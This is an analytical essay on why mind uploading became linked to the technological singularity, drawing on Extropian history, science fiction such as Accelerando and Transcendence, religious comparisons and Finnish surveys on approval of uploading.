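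Uploading was a personal hope for many Extropians. For *The Tomorrow People*, an *Observer* cover story, McClellan (1995) met a young man called Jay Prime Positive, who wanted several bodies, at least one of them female, and several copies of himself. McClellan also spoke to More, who said that he liked his own body and that uploading wasn't about getting rid of it. More thought people would still want bodies, but with something more effective than a brain inside. The long article never uses the word "singularity", and Jay could have planned his own future this way without expecting machines to become superintelligent.

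The movement was tiny. McClellan counted about 360 paying members and another 500 people who followed the mailing list.

### Four later versions

The best-known joke about the singularity, "the Rapture for nerds", comes from a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division*. In some Protestant teaching, the Rapture is the moment when Christ will take believers up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. In the novel, people living near Jupiter uploaded themselves, ran their minds faster and faster, and became the "fast folk". They took apart the moon Ganymede to build a wormhole, and many of them then went mad. Their successors attack the rest of the solar system with computer viruses.

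MacLeod's singularity therefore begins with uploading, much as it might in Hanson's scenario if the uploads learned to improve themselves. But MacLeod's narrator, Ellen May Ngwethu, belongs to a force that guards humanity against the fast folk, and she doesn't believe that uploads are conscious. She thinks the people who uploaded themselves died and left dangerous machines behind.

Uploading is much more of an everyday matter in Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*. People in his Bitchun Society record their minds regularly, and if they die, doctors load the latest recording into a fresh clone. The narrator, Julius, wakes up this way after somebody murders him at Disney World. Those who object to the process eventually die of old age, so the society never has to persuade them. Energy and goods are abundant, and people compete for reputation instead of money. But nobody has built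 a superintelligence, so this isn't a singularity by Vinge's definition.

Moravec had described such backups in 1986. He admitted that a recording preserves "you as you were", a slightly different person, but thought it would be a comfort in danger because most of you would survive. He also argued that destroying one of two identical copies immediately would do little harm, but that destroying it after a year of separate life would be murder. Doctorow makes this divergence part of his plot when Julius, whose implants have failed, refuses the usual repair because it would mean restoring an old backup and losing everything that had happened to him since.

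Stross's *Accelerando* comes closest to the usual expectation that uploading comes before the singularity. Near the beginning, researchers have uploaded some lobsters, and later a crew of uploaded people travels to another star in a spacecraft the size of a drinks can. Meanwhile, machines dismantle the inner planets to build a "Matrioshka brain", a set of computers arranged in shells around the Sun. Uploading precedes this change, but artificial minds that grew out of corporations and financial software play at least as large a part in causing it.

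The characters in Charles Stross's *Accelerando* disagree about when the singularity happened. One member of the uploaded crew argues that it happened in 1969, when engineers sent the first packets across the network that became the Internet. Uploading doesn't let people keep up with the new minds for long. These minds, which the humans call the Vile Offspring, run an economy that uploaded people can't understand or compete in, and many of those people end up as refugees near Saturn.

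Only *Transcendence* makes uploading look like a precondition. Will Caster, an AI researcher played by Johnny Depp, tells an audience that he uses "transcendence" for what other scientists call the singularity. His team has a powerful machine that still lacks full self-awareness. After an anti-technology activist shoots him with a radioactive bullet, his wife and a friend record his brain and load the result into the machine's hardware, using the method of a colleague who had already copied a monkey's mind. Once the uploaded Will reaches the Internet, he makes himself more powerful and invents technologies that nobody else understands.

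The plot of *Transcendence* treats copying a mind as the missing step between an ordinary computer and a superintelligence, but the film gives no reason to think the AI researchers couldn't have found another way. The SF Encyclopedia entry on the film compares it to *Lucy*, released the same year, in which a woman gains similar powers by taking an intelligence-boosting drug. Few viewers concluded from *Lucy* that a singularity requires drugs.

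### Somebody for the reader to follow

Writers may have connected uploading with the singularity partly because singularity stories are hard to write. Vinge's 1993 essay describes science fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place godlike beings millions of years away, but now even stories about interplanetary travel seemed to belong to a time they couldn't imagine. An uploaded character could help, because someone with human memories could live in that future and describe it to the reader.

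However, writers have found many other ways round it. SF Encyclopedia mentions stories that show the change through its effect on animals or through people immune to it, and stories that end before it arrives. In *Marooned in Realtime* the characters skip it. In Vinge's later novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a man controlled by a transcendent being can become a believable human character only after he loses his direct connection to it.

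An upload also helps the reader only while it remains fairly human. When Mr. Slippery returns to his ordinary mind in *True Names*, he can hardly understand what he did on the network, and feels like a fish trying to imagine being a man in an aeroplane. If Vinge had uploaded him and left him at full power, readers would have struggled to understand him too. Perhaps this is why Stross's uploads watch the largest changes from outside.

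Only two of the six works, *Accelerando* and *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, mainly follow people who have gone through some form of uploading. Mr. Slippery keeps his body, and MacLeod's narrator is fighting the uploads. In *Transcendence*, the audience mostly sees events through Will's wife and friend, who spend much of the film wondering whether the thing in the computer is still him. The upload gives the superintelligence a familiar face and a marriage, which makes it interesting to watch.

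Novelists' need for a viewpoint probably helped uploading stay in singularity fiction once it was there, but it can't explain why Moravec, who wasn't writing fiction, had already made the connection in 1986.

### The same writers and readers

A more ordinary explanation is that the same people liked both ideas. Moravec took one of his methods of transferring a mind from Vinge's novella, and Vinge in turn relied on Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in his 1993 essay. Around the same time, the artist Dike Blair published *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* and used Vinge's description of a singularity to explain why Moravec's forecasts became difficult beyond a certain point.

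Their readers overlapped as well. Hibbert and colleagues include a list of ten books that cover the basics of Extropian thought, among them *Mind Children*. Only two are fiction, and one is Marc Stiegler's *The Gentle Seduction*, whose title story has a character asking, "Have you ever heard of Singularity?" A large collection of science fiction paperbacks dominated More's apartment when McClellan visited him. Another Extropian made props for *Star Trek*, and a third had taken her first name from *Doctor Who*.

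By 1994 enthusiasm for the singularity was familiar enough for the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* to make fun of it, describing an illness whose victims talked excitedly about the singularity and called genetic engineering obsolete. Fans were still discussing the idea fifteen years later. *Murder in deep time* (2009) describes rereading *Marooned in Realtime* to prepare for a singularity panel at a science fiction convention.

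Citations, reading lists and magazine contents are good evidence of how uploading became associated with the singularity, because they don't require guessing what the writers were thinking. But the Extropians also wanted cryonics, smart drugs, electronic cash and private ownership of the oceans. Hardly anyone now thinks of private oceans as part of the singularity, so something about uploading must have made it a better fit.

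### The mind as a program

Uploading and AI both seem possible to someone who thinks of a mind as a program. If a brain works by processing information, a powerful enough computer could run a copy of it or a different program that is just as intelligent. Vinge reports that most participants in a 1992 workshop on thinking machines agreed that minds could exist outside biology. Most also accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than people generally believed. If so, Vinge thought, computer hardware might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

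Hibbert and colleagues show how such estimates produced a date. They give the brain 10^11 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, and assume each synapse carries up to 1,000 signals a second, for a total of 10^17 bits a second. A good computer chip in 1998 handled about 2 × 10^10. For the cost of one engineer, a company could buy 100 computers, which together handled 2 × 10^12 bits a second, 50,000 times less than the brain. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, sixteen doublings would close the gap in 32 years, at about 2030. This is close to 2035, which they give as the most common guess for the start of the singularity.

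Although this calculation isn't about uploading, its figure for the brain is also a rough estimate of the hardware an upload would need, so a reader could easily conclude that AI and uploading would arrive at about the same time. The calculation leaves out the software for an AI and the scan for an upload, which are such different problems that people could solve one decades before the other. Kurzweil, who shared this general view of the mind, thought an upload would need far more computing power than a machine of human intelligence.

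The shared assumption therefore explains why someone who believed in one technology usually found the other believable, but not why the two technologies should belong to a single event. Vinge accepted the assumption and still left uploading off his list. A singularity story can also do without it, as in Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985), where engineered cells transform humanity.

Moravec began with the view that a mind is entirely the product of matter. But he noticed that if a computer could copy a mind and run it elsewhere, the mind would have an identity apart from any particular machine. This resembles the idea of a soul, and Moravec said it had "clear dualistic implications".

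### An afterlife

An intelligence explosion would not necessarily benefit any particular person, and someone who correctly predicted one could die before it began. Religious stories about the end of the world usually offer individuals more. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, finds that prophecies of a coming perfect age always promise longer and healthier lives as well as a better society. In the Christian version, the righteous dead rise in new bodies that can't decay. In the singularity story, the intelligence explosion transforms the world and uploading provides the new body.

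The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has developed this comparison in most detail. In his work on "Apocalyptic AI", he argued that Moravec and Kurzweil repeat a pattern from ancient Jewish and Christian writings, in which people unhappy with the present world expect a new one and new bodies to live in it. In *There and Back Again*, Geraci (2011) calls popular science and fiction about uploading "authentic fakes", meaning secular practices that serve a real religious function for transhumanists. He thinks science fiction turned against the promise of uploading in the 1980s and took it up again in the twenty-first century. His examples of this return are *Accelerando* and *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, which he says make the singularity and digital immortality seem normal and so encourage people to believe in them.

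The general comparison is more convincing than the history. *True Names* (1981) ends with a dying woman about to live on in a computer, which her friend regards as good news. The two later novels Geraci discusses don't simply promote uploading. Stross's uploads lose the solar system to minds they can't understand, and Doctorow's narrator finds that restoring himself from a backup can erase his memory of part of his life.

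The philosopher Stephen Cave starts from the wish to live forever rather than from the end of the world. His book *Immortality* (2012) sorts people's hopes into four kinds: keeping the body alive, rising again in the body, having a soul that survives, and leaving a legacy. He treats uploading as a technological form of resurrection and objects to it on the familiar grounds that it could create duplicates. Cave's account explains the appeal of uploading without assuming that transhumanists borrowed from Christianity. But it would apply equally well if scientists developed uploading slowly in a world without superintelligence, so it must be combined with Geraci's to explain the link with the singularity.

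Many transhumanists dislike the religious comparison. Hughes, a transhumanist himself, says most believers in the singularity reject it angrily, although Kurzweil printed a joke picture of himself as a street prophet. Hughes quotes a list of replies from Wikipedia, which he suspects a believer wrote:

- The expectation rests on reason and evidence.
- Natural causes would bring the singularity about, and people would set them in motion.
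- The outcome is uncertain and depends on what people do.
- Insiders get no special privileges, and nobody takes revenge on unbelievers.

The reply about uncertainty is strong. A preacher of the Rapture is certain of the outcome, while the computer scientist Hugo de Garis, whom Hughes counts among the believers, fears that machines may destroy humanity. The reply about privilege is weaker. Hughes thinks most believers expect to be among the lucky ones who merge with superintelligence, along with other well-connected technical people. He also quotes Moravec's warning that other minds may consume humans "who dally too long on slow Earth", which closely resembles a punishment for converting too late.

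If the evidence for a singularity is good, its resemblance to a religious story doesn't make the prediction false. This is the reply that matters most to transhumanists, but it doesn't explain why uploading became part of the story. Someone could have excellent reasons for expecting superintelligence and still add uploading because they don't want to die.

If uploading entered the singularity story as an afterlife, it should be prominent where people discuss their own survival and rare where they discuss what would cause a singularity. The nonfiction roughly fits this pattern. Moravec follows his descriptions of mind transfer with a section headed "Afterlife", and the Extropians who looked forward to uploading often also planned to have themselves frozen. Good and Vinge were explaining what would cause runaway growth in intelligence, and neither included uploading. In *The Singularity*, Brand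 (1999) listed the mechanisms that enthusiasts then favoured. The list included self-copying nanomachines, machine intelligence and an Internet that wakes up, but not uploading. Hanson is the main exception, since he was interested in what uploads would do to the economy.

Brand's essay also shows that the religious comparison doesn't depend on uploading. A sudden change that carries part of humanity out of sight resembles the Rapture however it happens. Brand reports that some enthusiasts were already calling the event the "techno-rapture" and expected it in about 2035.

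In an introduction to *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, Vinge remembered wanting "supercomputers and artificial intelligence and effective immortality" when he was young. In his 1993 essay he put immortality among the best things people could ask of a singularity, but he doubted that it would satisfy them. A mind that never grew, he argued, would after a few thousand years look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. To live longer, it would have to become much greater than it had been, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could then have for the person who had wanted to live forever.

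## What shows that fiction shaped expectations

Fiction shaped expectations only if some people would now expect something different had they never come across the stories. Geraci makes this kind of causal claim in *There and Back Again* when he writes that novels like *Accelerando* encourage belief in the singularity and uploading. Evidence for such a claim has to come from readers, because a novel's contents can't show what anybody came to believe.

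### What readers meant by "Singularity"

By 2005 some science fiction readers were tired of the singularity. On the newsgroup rec.arts.sf.written, James Nicoll had asked for optimistic stories set in space in the near future, with no Singularity in them. Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, answered that the word had become slippery, and sorted its meanings from the most extreme to the most sensible:

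- The "Technorapture": something grows exponentially for a few hours, until everybody on Earth is uploaded and perhaps vanishes from the physical universe.
- A world of very advanced technology, where people can copy almost anything, including minds, and needn't die. It may contain no superhuman intelligence.
- Growing intelligence: people or machines become smarter and use this to become smarter still.
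- Beings too clever to write about. The editor John Campbell turned down a Vinge story about a superhuman with the words "You can't tell this story, and neither can anyone else."

Uploading is central to the Technorapture and common in the advanced-technology stories, but the other two meanings of "Singularity" don't require it. Sullivan thought a reader who asked for "no Singularity" might mean "No copies, backups, or uploads!"

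At least some readers, then, had merged the two ideas. Sullivan's main example of the Technorapture is *Marooned in Realtime*, but Vinge never explains where everyone went, so readers who took the disappearance for a mass upload must have picked up that idea somewhere else.

But Nicoll was describing what he wanted to read, not what he thought would happen. We also can't tell from one reader's list how common each meaning was, even in that newsgroup.

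The same blend appears outside fan discussions. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) described the singularity as the moment when humanity cuts itself off from its past by "tying our intelligence and consciousness to machines". This definition is close to Kurzweil's merger, but the post was about a novelist, so it could have come from either fiction or popular science.

### A novelist mistaken for a believer

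CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity* reprints an essay in which Charles Stross complained about emails from readers of his novel *Accelerando*. They took him for "some kind of fire-breathing extropian zealot" who thought the singularity and "the uploading of the libertarians" were close. His short reply was "Santa Claus doesn't exist."

The emails show that some readers mistook the novel for a sincere forecast. They don't show that those readers agreed with it.

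Stross's essay discusses superintelligent AI and uploading separately. He thought human-level AI unlikely, because human intelligence evolved to serve human bodies and because customers would want machines without motives of their own. This argument has held up poorly, since AI systems without human bodies now do some of the research at leading labs.

He was more open to uploading, which he called "not obviously impossible" unless one is a crude dualist. He expected it to cause a religious conflict worse than the one over abortion, because if copying the brain copies the whole person, there seems to be no separate soul to go to heaven. Several commenters thought religions would adapt more easily than he expected, and one believer replied that Christianity has no fundamental problem with intelligent beings that lack souls.

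Stross also suspected that the mind would be easier to upload than the body and its surroundings. He quoted Moravec's 1993 essay "Pigs in Cyberspace", which compares an uploaded human among AI programs to someone in a diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. Moravec expected economic pressure to make uploads give up their cumbersome simulated bodies. Stross thought our inherited attachment to the living world would keep pulling us back to it, or to a simulation we couldn't tell from it.

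So Stross, who wrote the best-known novel to combine the two ideas, thought that uploading might happen one day but that an AI explosion wouldn't. Hanson, who had written about uploads since 1994, was also sceptical of runaway self-improving AI. Stross linked to a post in which Hanson said so, and Hanson linked back to Stross in Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity*.

Stross had taken part in Extropian discussions since the early 1990s, before he wrote *Accelerando*. AFP, which interviewed him twenty years after the novel came out, reports that the novel's ideas had circulated in Silicon Valley since the late 1980s. Stross told the agency he had been "trying to bottle up all the future shock" he felt as an overworked programmer at a start-up. In this case believers clearly influenced the fiction, though the fiction may also have influenced its readers later.

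Some direct testimony supports influence in the other direction. Danaylov (2011), who runs a blog and podcast about the singularity, says *Accelerando* was at least part of the reason he started them. This is good evidence that the novel moved one person to spread the idea, but he doesn't say that it originally convinced him of the idea or led him to think uploading had to come before a singularity.

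### Who approves of uploading

The most systematic evidence comes from Finland. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 people in total. Participants read a short story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines (in the first two studies) or swallows them in a capsule (in the other two). The machines replace his neurons one by one and copy them to a computer. His body falls limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated his action on a scale from 1 to 7 by answering questions such as whether it should be illegal.

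They had already rated their interest in science fiction, also from 1 to 7. In every study, those who were more interested approved more, even after the researchers allowed for other traits, such as how much a person cared about moral purity.

| Study | Participants | Extra approval for each extra point of interest in science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 268 US residents, online | 0.10 |
| Study 1 | 160 visitors to a Finnish library | 0.24 |
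| Study 2 | 221 visitors to the same library | 0.29 |
| Study 3 | 303 members of Finnish student associations, online | 0.21 |

The association between interest in science fiction and approval is fairly consistent but modest. If two people's interest differs by three points, the more interested person's approval should be about 0.3 points higher based on the pilot's estimate, or 0.9 points higher based on Study 2's. The final models, which included all the other traits, explained between 9 and 32 percent of the differences in approval.

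Two of the studies were also experiments in which the researchers varied the story. In Study 1, they randomly changed where the scientist's mind went: a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. In Study 2, they changed whether his heart stopped and whether the story described his feelings afterwards. None of these changes made a detectable difference. The researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to read science fiction, so the studies can't show that reading it caused the approval.

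The questionnaire also mixes exposure with liking, because it asks people both whether they are major consumers of science fiction and whether they find it interesting. Participants answered these questions before reading the story, and people who have just said they like science fiction may judge a character in a science fiction story more kindly.

A bigger problem for the claim about expectations is that the researchers measured moral approval and didn't ask whether or when uploading would happen, or what it had to do with a singularity. A person could approve of the scientist and still think uploading impossible. The researchers also chose a method that destroys the brain, to avoid the problem of two people with one identity. The story follows the old convention that the character simply wakes up in his new home, so participants were judging a transfer that had already succeeded.

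Later papers have looked mostly at other traits. PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* reports a 2021 follow-up that linked approval to a manipulative personality. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,007 people about meaning in life and the afterlife, but didn't analyse science fiction. They write in their introduction that "exposure to science fiction increases acceptance" of uploading and cite the 2018 paper, which shows only that the two are correlated. But near the end they say that this line of research has found associations without explaining them.

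### What AI researchers and billionaires read

Any effect of fiction on the expectations of the people who build AI could matter more than its effect on the public. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) summarised interviews with twenty AI researchers in the UK about their reading. Stories had influenced their choice of career and research topics, their sense of community, how they explained their work, and how they thought about its ethics and possible effects on society. One researcher traced her career partly to Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Another said William Gibson's *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a cooler interface, though it hadn't given them their ideas.

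Dillon is sceptical of stronger claims. She says proven cases of a story directly inspiring an invention are very rare, and that the famous ones often turn out to be untrue. For example, Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a technical magazine in 1945, although he is supposed to have invented it in fiction.

The part of the interviews closest to this subject concerns future societies. Researchers named Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, but Dillon's summary doesn't mention uploading. The academic version, *What AI researchers read*, which she wrote with Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard, presents the interviews as a pilot study. McCarty (2022), in *AI & SF?*, was still looking for comprehensive studies of the subject when that paper appeared, and repeated Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's remark that empirical work had been lacking.

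Technology billionaires talk about their favourite novels more publicly. Stross thinks the influence is obvious, and in a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, he says the billionaires read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". Nautilus links Bill Gates to Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land* and Sergey Brin to Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*. Boucher and McAvan say in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman have all declared a preference for Banks.

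A favourite novel is weak evidence about the source of a belief, because people can choose favourites that suit what they already think. Banks's Culture novels also fit poorly with the claim that uploading is a precondition. In them, superintelligent AIs called Minds run a civilisation, and they aren't copies of anybody. A billionaire who formed his expectations from these books would probably expect superintelligence to come from AI rather than uploading.

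### Other explanations

People who like the idea of uploading may simply seek out stories about it. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 like the idea, and 60 percent of them read science fiction, compared with 30 percent of everyone else. Then 120 of the town's 360 readers like uploading, which is a third, compared with 80 of the 640 non-readers, or one in eight. A survey would find a strong association between reading science fiction and liking uploading even if no book had changed anyone's mind. It is plausible that readers select themselves this way, given that Stross, in The WELL's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), describes his audience as internet geeks who know about computers and are interested in "things get smarter".

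Materialism might also lead people both to enjoy this fiction and to approve of uploading. Sullivan suggested that the singularity is about taking materialism seriously, since anyone who sees bodies and brains as machines can imagine improving or copying them. He thought this might explain why Banks, Ken MacLeod and Stross, who belonged to the same circle of friends in Scotland, wrote so much about these ideas. Laakasuo and colleagues allowed for religiosity in some of their studies, but religiosity is only a rough guide to whether someone thinks a mind is a physical process.

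Popular science also spread this picture. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and the novel *Accelerando* both came out in 2005, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more. Journalists who gave 2045 as the year of digital immortality were using Kurzweil's date for the singularity, so that mistake, at least, came from popular science.

Fiction and popular science are hard to separate, though, because they borrowed from each other. Moravec took one of his methods of uploading from Vinge's *True Names*, and the Finnish researchers based their test story on Moravec. Someone who learned about uploading from Moravec's *Mind Children* could therefore have got part of the idea from *True Names* without reading it. A study that statistically controlled for the effect of popular science would also remove some of the effect of fiction.

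The wish to survive death is far older than either. In an essay discussed at *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, Stross traced singularity thinking to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian religious thinker who wanted science to raise the dead. The 2023 survey supports this explanation. People who believed that death is the end gave uploading an average approval of 4.58 out of 7, compared with 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among those who believed in an afterlife.

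The 2018 evidence on this point is weaker. People with more anxiety about death approved of uploading somewhat more, but the effect was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers controlled for sexual disgust. The researchers also reported that people who condemn suicide were more accepting of uploading, and concluded that participants saw uploading as extending life. But by their description, a high score on the suicide questionnaire means approval of suicide, which would reverse the finding.

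The wish to survive explains why uploading appeals to people, but it is too old to explain why some began to hope in the late twentieth century that computers could keep them alive. That idea had to come from fiction or popular science. The wish also doesn't explain why anyone would think uploading must come before a singularity, since a person who only wants to live on would be just as happy to be uploaded afterwards.

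### Evidence that could decide between them

The explanations could all be partly true, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Fiction changes expectations | People given a story with uploading in it expect uploading more, weeks later, than people given a different story |
| Popular science changes them | A magazine article with the same content works at least as well |
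| People want to survive death | Fear of death predicts the expectation even where few people know the stories |
| People choose fiction that suits them | Liking the idea predicts reading the fiction later, but reading it doesn't change anyone's view |

A good experiment would randomly assign each reader one of at least two stories about a singularity, including one that begins with an upload and one that begins with an AI. If only the readers of the upload story came to think that uploading has to happen first, their fear of death or taste in books would be unlikely to explain the difference. A negative result would be less informative, because one short story might have little effect compared with years of films and novels.

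To study those years, researchers could repeatedly ask the same people about their reading and their expectations, and see which changes first. If a film like *Transcendence* reached some countries months before others, they could also check whether expectations shifted in the same order, as they should have if the film shaped them.

Mistakes could provide another clue, because people who make the same unusual mistake may have learned it from the same source. Someone who thinks uploading takes only a moment, for example, may have learned that from a film. But not every mistake is evidence of fiction's influence. Laakasuo and colleagues begin with shamans, witches and ancient Egyptians, whose spirits were believed to leave the body long before anyone wrote science fiction. Someone who imagines a mind as a single thing that moves might have got the idea from religion, or from no particular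 source.

Any of these studies would need a question about necessity, such as "Could there be a singularity if nobody were ever uploaded?" A devoted reader of *Accelerando* might approve of uploading, expect it soon, and still answer yes.
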